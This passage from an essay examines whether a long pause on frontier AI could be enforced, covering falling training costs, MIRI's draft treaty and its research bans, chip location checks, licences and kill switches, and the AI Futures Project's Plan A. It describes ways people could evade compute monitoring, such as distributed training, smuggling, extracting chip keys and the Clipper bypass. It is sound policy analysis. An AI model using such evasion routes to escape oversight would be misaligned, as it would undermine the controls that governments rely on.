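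On average, multiplying computation by *e* (about 2.7) raised ability by 0.168. The best models had been improving by 0.297 a year more than their extra computation could explain. To gain that much from computation alone, a developer would need about six times as much of it (*e*^(0.297/0.168)).

The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold saving each year. At the low end, the number of chips in the example would never fall, and at the high end the run would fit on one chip in about two years. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.168. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold saving and the Llama 3.1 models alone a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but can't explain it. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they got a saving of about ninefold.

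Older estimates are lower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching a well-known image classifier from 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019. At that rate, about 1.7-fold a year, governments would have some fifteen years before the example reached one chip. MIRI's draft treaty uses the threefold rate in the table, which comes from an earlier study of language models. On the central estimates, the date is between four and a half and fifteen years away. That range is too wide to plan on, but even its upper end is shorter than the "potentially decades" that the treaty is meant to last.

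A disclosure in December 2026 suggests that frontier systems already need less computation than outsiders believed. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the assumptions above, 32,000 chips would take about 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Colossus, which has 200,000 chips, could do this in about two weeks.

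The treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶. But if methods kept improving sixfold a year, developers could train a model as good as those Claude models within the limit in about two and a half years. At a threefold rate, it would take a little over four. Some of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶, so developers could match those within the limit sooner.

On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this very bad news for most agreements that rely on checking computation. The user's example was Plan A, which allows researchers to publish better methods on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another participant concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov, a regular commenter on the site, was less alarmed. He pointed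 out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. He guessed that training one of them took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that reproducing it with the latest methods would still take about 10²⁶.

Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower threshold. It called 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. If progress is sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of it. The lower threshold would cover more models but still apply only to large companies, which is far from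 policing individuals. Anthropic's change does support Hanson's prediction that regulators would have to keep lowering their limits.

The rate may be rising. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs stop growing. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss had improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The models' measured capabilities had not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why. Loss can also fall because a company uses more computation, so the estimate is only weak evidence that methods are improving faster.

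### Home computers and scattered data centres

According to Epoch AI, a single gaming GPU that costs less than $2,500 can already run models that match the best available six to twelve months earlier. The real gap may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on particular tests. Since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download, including those too large for a home computer, have trailed the best private models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index.

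These figures are for running a finished model, which takes far less computation than training one, so they don't mean that anyone can train a frontier model at home. But if the weights of a dangerous model became public, a government might have to worry about home computers within a year, even if training got no cheaper. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before such a model exists, and warn that controlling how people run models would take more invasive measures than controlling training.

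Police can also lose sight of a training run if it is spread over many places. The chips in a data centre constantly exchange results over connections much faster than the internet, but developers have found ways to exchange results less often. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained the language model INTELLECT-1 on computers spread over three continents. The run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of the treaty's limit and a tiny fraction of a frontier run. Training on this scale does not threaten a pause today. If larger distributed runs became practical, inspectors could no longer rely on finding one large building with its own power supply, and would have to track smaller groups of chips or the traffic between them. The LessWrong commenter of 2023 had expected governments to respond with this kind of more invasive monitoring.

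Even now, inspectors would have to look beyond a few famous companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud companies, other businesses and governments have the rest and use it mostly for other purposes.

### Whether a pause would also slow the methods

The calculation so far assumes that methods improve every year whatever governments do. But researchers have to test their ideas, often in large experiments. If a pause bans these experiments, methods should improve more slowly, and the number of chips needed should fall more slowly too.

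In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) present a mathematical model in which spending on computation also produces better methods. They measure ability by "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. Because time horizons and computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that one must grow in proportion to the other. In the model, if growth in computation slows, growth in ability slows too. The model assumes that AI cannot keep improving through software alone, so it cannot show that this won't happen.

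There is also historical evidence that some improvements matter only at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grows as models get bigger, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Developers also used a poor balance between model size and the amount of training text until 2022, when DeepMind corrected it with Chinchilla. The correction may have come late because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge.

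During a pause, researchers who can only run small tests would therefore miss some improvements. The savings measured on large models may also not carry over to small ones. Ho and colleagues assume the same yearly saving at every scale because they lacked the data to check, and they acknowledge that savings could come faster for large runs. If so, the last rows of the table, where a run needs only a handful of chips, are the least reliable.

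The Transformer is also the best example of why this effect is unreliable. In 2017 its inventors at Google trained the largest version in their paper on eight GPUs in three and a half days, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by their estimate. The smallest run the draft treaty would monitor uses over 400 times as many. Large experiments later showed how good the idea was, but its inventors didn't need one to come up with it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress at the threefold rate.

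A pause would probably slow improvements in training methods without stopping them, and even a partial slowdown would help. If progress went at half its usual pace, so that the computation needed fell only sixfold in two years, it would take nine years instead of four and a half before the training in the example needed only one chip. A five-year pause could then end while dangerous training still needed a cluster of chips, but a pause of several decades would last beyond that point unless governments also restricted research.

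### What the draft treaty would limit

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty does restrict research. Scher and colleagues explain that if methods kept improving threefold a year, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and call it "certainly not morally desirable" to try. The treaty therefore covers papers but not ordinary computers, the two things Barnett thought a government might have to inspect.

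Its limits on training have several levels:

- **Below 10²² operations**, anyone may train a model without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, developers must hand over their code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴**, training is illegal, apart from exemptions for such things as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
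- **For models that existed before the treaty**, further training above 10²³ operations is illegal.

The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training hard to break. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility. They would still own the chips and could use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume that each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ lower-precision operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation. At the slower computing speed assumed earlier, the larger run would take about five years.

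The cap would affect few hobbyists, since few have $500,000 to spend on chips, but it depends on training methods not becoming more efficient. Without a research ban, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be trained on 16 chips in 90 days after about three years if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or five years if it improved threefold. The drafters already consider a 16-chip cap difficult to enforce and say it might have to fall to eight.

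The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training of general AI systems, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips and chip manufacturing. Its technical body would decide which research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate, would remain legal.

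Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

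### Whether the research limits revive the objection of 2000

More and Trei objected to Joy because he wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge. Their objection applies almost unchanged to the draft treaty, which does so explicitly. Under the treaty, a computer scientist could go to prison for publishing a more efficient training method, even if nobody had built anything dangerous with it.

Scher and colleagues answer partly with precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government. The United States also restricted exports of encryption until 1996. It remained a democracy throughout, which counts against the claim that limits on research must lead to tyranny. But neither precedent settles whether such limits are lawful or effective. In 1979 the government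 tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the secrecy law violates free speech. Encryption spread around the world despite the export restrictions. AI methods resemble encryption more than bomb design, because anyone with a computer can try them.

The more people who could do the forbidden research, the more the treaty revives the reach argument. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. If the authorities also had to watch employees of hardware companies, they would be watching around a million people, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could interview 5,000 people without anything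 like a police state. Watching tens of millions would be mass surveillance, though still of less than 1% of the world's population. Postrel, by comparison, had imagined inspectors watching six billion people.

The smaller numbers are reasonable as long as useful research takes rare skill and a large laboratory. AI is weakening both conditions. The treaty's drafters judged that existing systems, as of August 2025, did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that by late 2026, AI systems had begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Someone who runs a capable research system has less need for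 expert colleagues, and inspectors who keep a list of human experts would miss that person. The authorities would then need to know what people ask their AI systems to do, which is much closer to the surveillance that Joy's critics feared.

The treaty also gives some support to the inseparability argument. Its research ban is meant to be narrow, but the treaty acknowledges that the ban must be "somewhat broad within AI" and might have to cover other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain. Some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on improving those processes could hold back ordinary electronics too. The ban would still be far narrower than the one Kurzweil described, but it would probably widen, since the technical body can redraw its boundary whenever conditions change.

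The draft contains some safeguards against abuse of power. Inspectors may not take data away from a training site, and their access to it must be logged. The technical body's director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approved it. A researcher's own government could supervise interviews by foreign officials.

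Most of these rules protect governments and companies from one another, and do less for researchers whose own government wants to silence them. To keep sensitive information confidential, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from intelligence agencies, under which an agency may not pass on information it receives, possibly even to oversight bodies, without the consent of the agency that supplied it. That might protect researchers' privacy, but it could also hide abuse of researchers from the people who are supposed to prevent it.

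Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the treaty to monitor researchers and centralise AI, but consider the alternative worse. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. If they are right about what superintelligence could do, a ministry that tracks a few thousand researchers is the smaller danger. The comparison will be less convincing to someone who expects AI to spread among many competing companies and countries. Scher and colleagues also cite the American government's existing surveillance, including of its own people, as a precedent for the powers they propose. This precedent shows that governments can acquire such powers, but gives little reassurance about how they would use them.

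The drafters also admit that the treaty might fail. World leaders could come to fear that a secret project will build superintelligence despite the ban. They would then have to weigh that risk against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves.

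## Replies in both debates: narrower bans, technical locks and site inspection

In its draft treaty, MIRI accepts severe powers as necessary for a long halt. Others have looked for limits that need less policing. Kurzweil suggested several in 2000 as alternatives to Joy's plan, and people working on AI have since proposed close equivalents for computer chips.

### Narrowing the ban

Kurzweil thought he and Joy disagreed only about how finely to draw the line between what to give up and what to keep. His main example of fine-grained relinquishment was a ban on machines that can copy themselves in nature, which he took from a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group Drexler founded. The ban would still allow replicators that run on a manufactured chemical, because they could multiply in a factory tank but not in a forest, so industry could keep nearly everything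 it wanted from the technology.

The guideline answers the inseparability argument well and also weakens the world-government argument. Most governments would have little reason to cheat, because replicators that survive outdoors would be of little use except as weapons.

The guideline does not answer the reach argument, and it may make the problem worse. A thriving nanotechnology industry would train thousands of people who could build the forbidden machines, and an inspector would have to study a machine's design to tell whether it was permitted. Kurzweil presented the guideline as professional ethics, which might restrain a careless engineer but not a malicious one. He also gave nobody the job of enforcing it, so the abuse-of-power argument would barely apply until a government tried to make the guideline binding.

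AI proposals that apply only to training runs above a computing threshold are also narrow bans, but they set the limit by size. Because large runs need thousands of chips, these proposals answer the reach argument much better than the Foresight guideline does. Inspectors would struggle to see the property that the guideline forbids, even though it is exactly the one people fear. A computing threshold is easy to check, but size is a rough guide to danger, so the threshold can stop a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one.

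An AI threshold also reduces the gain from cheating less than a ban on replicators that can survive in the wild. Industry has little use for such replicators, but the most capable AI systems are the ones companies and armies most want. Narrowing an AI ban therefore leaves the world-government argument nearly as strong as before.

### Replicators that cannot copy themselves alone

Kurzweil's other example was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. A bacterium contains the DNA it needs to make another bacterium, so one that escapes from a laboratory takes the whole plan with it. Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture" for nanomachines that would work differently:

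1. A central computer stores the instructions for building a copy.
2. It broadcasts them one step at a time to the replicators, which can carry out a step but cannot store the whole sequence.
3. Each replicator performs the step and waits for the next one.
4. If the broadcast stops, or a replicator drifts out of range, the copying stops too.

Kurzweil thought this made nanotechnology safer than biotechnology in one respect, since nobody can do the same with ordinary living cells. He expected that engineers might eventually replace the DNA in cells with nanotechnology and then control the cells' reproduction from outside.

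Broadcasting would protect strongly against the laboratory accident that Joy feared, but much less against an attacker, who could build replicators with a memory. The lock restrains only people who choose to install it, so a government that wanted to stop everyone else would again have to find them, wherever they worked.

### Chips that report where they are

Chips are a better place for a lock because almost nobody can make advanced chips. An attacker would need a factory equipped with ASML's lithography machines to make them without the lock.

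The simplest proposal is a location check. Each chip holds a secret key that it never reveals. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore in under 25 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai.

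A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by adding delay, but cannot make it seem nearer. The main way to cheat is to extract the key and put it in another device close to the server. Ordinary network delays also make the result less precise. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border.

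American lawmakers have proposed such checks in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, would let companies track chips through inspections, written assurances or location signals. The industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed it.

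Nvidia has acted without waiting for legislation. On 30 November it said that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use its free Fleet Intelligence software to help prevent smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software combines signal delay with other server data and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The Colossus supercomputer had about twice that many chips in 2025. Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would begin.

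A location check does not reveal what a chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, stresses this in reply to people who call the checks spyware. It adds that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as power use and temperature. This is a fair defence of location checks on privacy grounds, but the same limit means they cannot enforce a pause by themselves, because a chip in a legal location can take part in an illegal training run.

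### Chips that need permission

A stronger lock would make a chip stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence. The chip's maker would build in a counter and a way to check the regulator's digital signature. Each signed licence would allow a certain amount of computation. The chip would count down as it used this up, then stop at zero until it received another licence.

At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for an H100, a licence for 10²¹ operations would last about a month. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would use 10,000 licences. A regulator could therefore notice, without seeing any of a company's data, that the company was requesting enough licences for a forbidden run, but it could not tell training from other heavy use by counting licences alone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could eventually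 report more, such as which training techniques a developer used, while protecting the developer's secrets. It also proposes checking how chips are connected, because training a leading model requires very fast links between them.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, includes a third kind of lock, cryptographic software that would let either government halt the chips' work at any time. The chips would have cruder off switches until the software is ready.

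| Lock | What the device needs | What the server's operator learns | What the operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcast architecture | The next building instruction | Little, unless the replicators report back | Stop the copying, or send different instructions |
| Location check | A secret key | Roughly where the chip is | Report a missing chip |
| Renewable licence | A signed, unexpired licence | How much computing each owner asks for | Refuse to renew |
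| Plan A's halt | Software that obeys both governments | Nothing from the lock itself; audits supply the rest | Stop the chip at once |

Locks on chips answer much of the reach argument, because the chip itself enforces the limits and nobody has to visit its owner. They do not cover the many chips already sold without them, or chips that a country makes for itself. They also do not answer the abuse-of-power argument, because whoever runs the server controls both Merkle's replicators and licensed chips, whether that is a careful regulator, a dictator or a thief with stolen keys.

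### Nvidia's objection and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia objected to such locks in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., which responded to both the US and Chinese governments. US politicians wanted chips that would report their location and not start for unauthorized users, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. A Chinese regulator had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so it had a commercial reason to reject the idea firmly.

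NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in off switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could shut down the machines that depend on the chips. It compares the switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps in case he decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

The post also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper scrambled telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in Clipper, that the stored keys were an obvious target, and that people lost confidence in the whole system.

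Clipper's best-known flaw is a less straightforward precedent than Nvidia suggests. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption and shut the government out. Each call began with a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. Clipper is therefore at least as clear an example of how a determined owner may defeat a lock as of how a hacker may take it over. Both are problems for a pause, since the first would make the ban weak and the second would make it dangerous.

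Clipper also gave the government access to people's conversations, which neither a location check nor a licence does. Nvidia's list of machines at risk includes hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and games consoles, while most proposals concern data-centre chips. A lock limited to those chips would put fewer lives at risk, though a hacker who stopped every AI data centre at once could still do enormous damage.

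Nvidia distinguishes a hidden hardware switch from software that customers knowingly install and control themselves. Fleet Intelligence is software, and the company has not added an off switch. But once Nvidia requires a customer to run a tracking program, the customer has little control over it. Since 2025, Nvidia has moved closer to the lawmakers' position. Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

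### Sharing the keys

One way to address the problem of who runs the server is to divide control, as Bostrom suggested for surveillance systems. It is hard to choose, though, between letting any keyholder stop the chips and requiring all of them to agree. Suppose two governments hold keys and each has a 2% chance per year of wanting to stop the chips for a bad reason. If either can act alone, the chance of at least one such shutdown over ten years is about 33%. If both must act in the same year, it falls to about 0.4%, provided their reasons are unrelated. But requiring both to act would let a government that was secretly breaking the agreement veto the shutdown meant to stop it.

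Plan A lets either government act. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that this would allow the United States and China to cripple each other's economies almost at will, even in a quarrel unrelated to AI. For example, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain from stopping everyone's chips. The critic also doubted the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect an incoming missile, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

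### Accepting some surveillance

In the same article, Kurzweil called for "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement organizations" in addition to narrow bans and technical locks, along with regulators and defences designed for each technology. He noted that intelligence agencies already used software to pick out suspicious words in a large volume of telephone calls. He recognised that such surveillance was contentious, and mentioned the disputes over the FBI's Carnivore system for reading email and over proposals to give police a "trap door" into encrypted messages, the idea behind Clipper. He saw balancing privacy and protection as a profound challenge, but offered no rule for doing it.

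A few months later Kurzweil warned that giving up nearly all technology would take a totalitarian system. The two positions are compatible, but together they show that he objected much more to the breadth of Joy's ban than to surveillance. He accepted most of the reach argument, including that the police may have to monitor a great many people if nearly anyone might misuse the technology. He rejected only its last step, because he expected a free society to survive that monitoring. He proposed no safeguards of his own, so he did not answer the abuse-of-power argument. Nor did he say how police forces in different countries would cooperate, which leaves the world-government argument unanswered.

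Companies now monitor what people type to AI systems in a similar way. In February 2026, someone whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned months earlier over scenarios of gun violence killed eight people in Canada. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the account did not meet their threshold for reporting. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recounts this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and argues that people who fear the surveillance needed to regulate AI already live with worse. He adds that banks report suspicious payments, and that hardly anyone called the January rules on vetting chip customers dystopian.

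This is a reasonable complaint about inconsistency, but it does not justify any new power. Some of his readers replied that they hated the existing surveillance too and did not want more.

### Watching buildings instead of people

Alexander's main argument is that regulating chips does not require watching individuals. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly review of AI news, had made a similar case in June 2023 in reply to critics who described limits on computing as a threat to everyone's privacy. He denied that anyone was proposing a global surveillance state.

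Mowshowitz argued that the bottlenecks in chipmaking let governments regulate advanced chips as they regulate other trade. They could design a tracking system that reveals nothing until someone gathers enough chips in one place to break the rules. If they suspected an illegal training run, they could get a warrant and search the building. He also considered Yudkowsky's stricter idea of allowing such chips only in registered data centres. He thought an absolute rule might need less surveillance than a flexible one, because officials would not have to work out which private owners were dangerous.

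His denial was a little too sweeping. The LessWrong commenter who replied quoted an AI policy specialist who saw no plausible future with advanced AI that avoided both global surveillance and centralised power. Mowshowitz also conceded that if training became cheap enough in later decades, governments might have to choose between restricting ordinary computers and letting anyone build a human-level AI, though he thought they could make that choice when they knew more. So he answered the reach argument for the present but did not rebut Barnett's prediction about the future.

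Alexander compares chip rules to the American system for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and keep records. Doctors and patients find the paperwork maddening, he writes, but the system has not turned the country into a panopticon. He estimates that the chip industry is now more heavily regulated than about half of other industries, and that the rules would raise that to about 95% and increase prices by perhaps a few per cent.

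This is a clever reply to Gilmore, who compared enforcing Joy's ban to the drug war. Alexander accepts that banning cocaine led to home raids and violent cartels. But the same American law, the Controlled Substances Act, also covers Xanax. Cocaine is much harder to control because growers and smugglers can supply it without dealing with a licensed factory. On this comparison, chip rules will resemble the paperwork for Xanax as long as nobody can make good chips in secret or do without them.

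### What Plan A would track

Alexander was defending *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario that sets out Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander is not a detached judge of the scenario, since he explains in *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, that he wrote some of it. He adds that he contributed less than he had to the group's previous scenario and chose not to be listed as a co-author.

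Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres register and accept inspections. The two governments locate existing chips from sales records and electricity use, then move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Data centres that train AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to be. Alexander says the necessary equipment would take another year or two to develop.

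The planners estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had ten million chips as fast as an H100, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. But keeping them together would make them easier to find, and the planners expect that a country using only its hidden chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

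Under the plan, companies may train better systems in the early 2030s, up to a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the middle of the decade, the governments pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on safety.

The arrangement is meant to last only a decade or two, because treaties tend to break down, hidden projects eventually catch up, and training gets cheaper. Alexander admits that completely stopping the fall in training costs "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions or a generalized slowdown of economic progress". Plan A therefore accepts much of Barnett's argument but is meant to end before that argument applies. This is a better reply than denying that costs will fall, but it works only if researchers solve the safety problem on schedule. If they don't, governments will have to choose between letting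 the deal lapse and extending it with harsher powers.

The time limit also partly answers the abuse-of-power argument, because the enforcers are not supposed to keep their powers forever. But around 2040, once the governments are convinced that the AI systems are trustworthy, they give those systems final control over such things as nuclear weapons instead of returning that power to the public in the usual way. People continue to run day-to-day policy. Someone who fears an authority that nobody can remove may find this outcome worse than the inspections.

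Plan A only partly answers the world-government argument. Two rival powers audit each other, and other countries join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", in return for data centres and a share of the benefits. This avoids rule by a single state, but two states would still set the rules for everyone else. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections cannot settle who keeps the lead or who sets the thresholds. Washington might reject a deal that gave China time to catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved America's lead as containment. The LessWrong critic found no procedure for settling disputes before one side switched off the other's chips.

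### When everyone's work passes through the sites

The same critic made the strongest reply to the idea of monitoring buildings instead of people. Plan A predicts that most of the economy will run on AI. If people use it to write, plan businesses, seek advice and organise political campaigns, nearly everything they do will pass through the licensed data centres. According to the critic, the plan would give governments physical access to that traffic in readable form, so inspectors could monitor people without entering their homes.

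The plan promises "zero data retention" for some consumer services, meaning the company keeps no record of what people ask. But the critic reported that the full guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, with a partial version for another 100 million and none for up to 100 billion. If the world used all of those allowances, only about a millionth of its AI computing would have the full guarantee. The plan has no penalty for a government that dropped the guarantee and kept the rest.

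A co-author replied that surveillance would probably be worse without the plan, since fewer companies and countries would have leading AI systems and the public would know less about them. He also said that the plan would still work fairly well if computing were far more private. This concession is important because it suggests that training can be controlled without access to people's conversations.

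After 2030, Plan A would also end the training of new open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, though he suspects that by then they will be too expensive to give away. Plan A would instead have companies publish their research methods, so that rivals in several countries can build comparable systems. It forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less hopeful, because a government could adopt the ban and ignore the requirement to share methods. He also argues that uncontrolled AI is the greater threat to freedom, since the winner of an unrestricted race might leave ordinary people with hardly any say.

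### Locks on personal computers

Many of Alexander's readers were more worried about their own machines. He assured them that Plan A would not require a licence for a phone or laptop. He put the price of an H100 at about $40,000. Someone training a single leading model on consumer devices instead would need to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly.

But the plan provides for a time when consumer hardware becomes a risk. If production were on course to reach about twice its present level, governments might cap it and let companies trade allowances, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or sooner if AI causes an economic boom.

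Some readers feared that redesign most. One, who ran a home workstation built from old server parts, did not want a computer that restricts which programs its owner may run. Others doubted that the redesign was possible. Training AI and drawing game graphics rely mostly on the same kind of arithmetic. Specialised AI chips are much better at training, and regulators can restrict them by their specifications, but stopping a general-purpose chip from doing that arithmetic for one purpose and not another is far harder. An expert who had advised the US government on chip exports spent months looking for a way to identify only the most dangerous uses while preserving other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

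Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it sold gaming cards that detected when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 independent programmers had restored full speed on most of the others. The episode shows that a manufacturer can restrict what people do with a chip they own, but that many owners will try to remove the restriction.

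A regulator could limit performance instead of judging purposes, as officials do for many other products. But manufacturers would then have a reason to design chips just below the limit. After the American export restrictions of October 2022, Nvidia produced slower versions of its data-centre chips that met the rules. A year later the government tightened the limits to cover them. The new rules were aimed at Chinese data centres, but they also restricted sales to China of the RTX 4090, a graphics card made for gamers. Gamers elsewhere could still buy the card without registering it.
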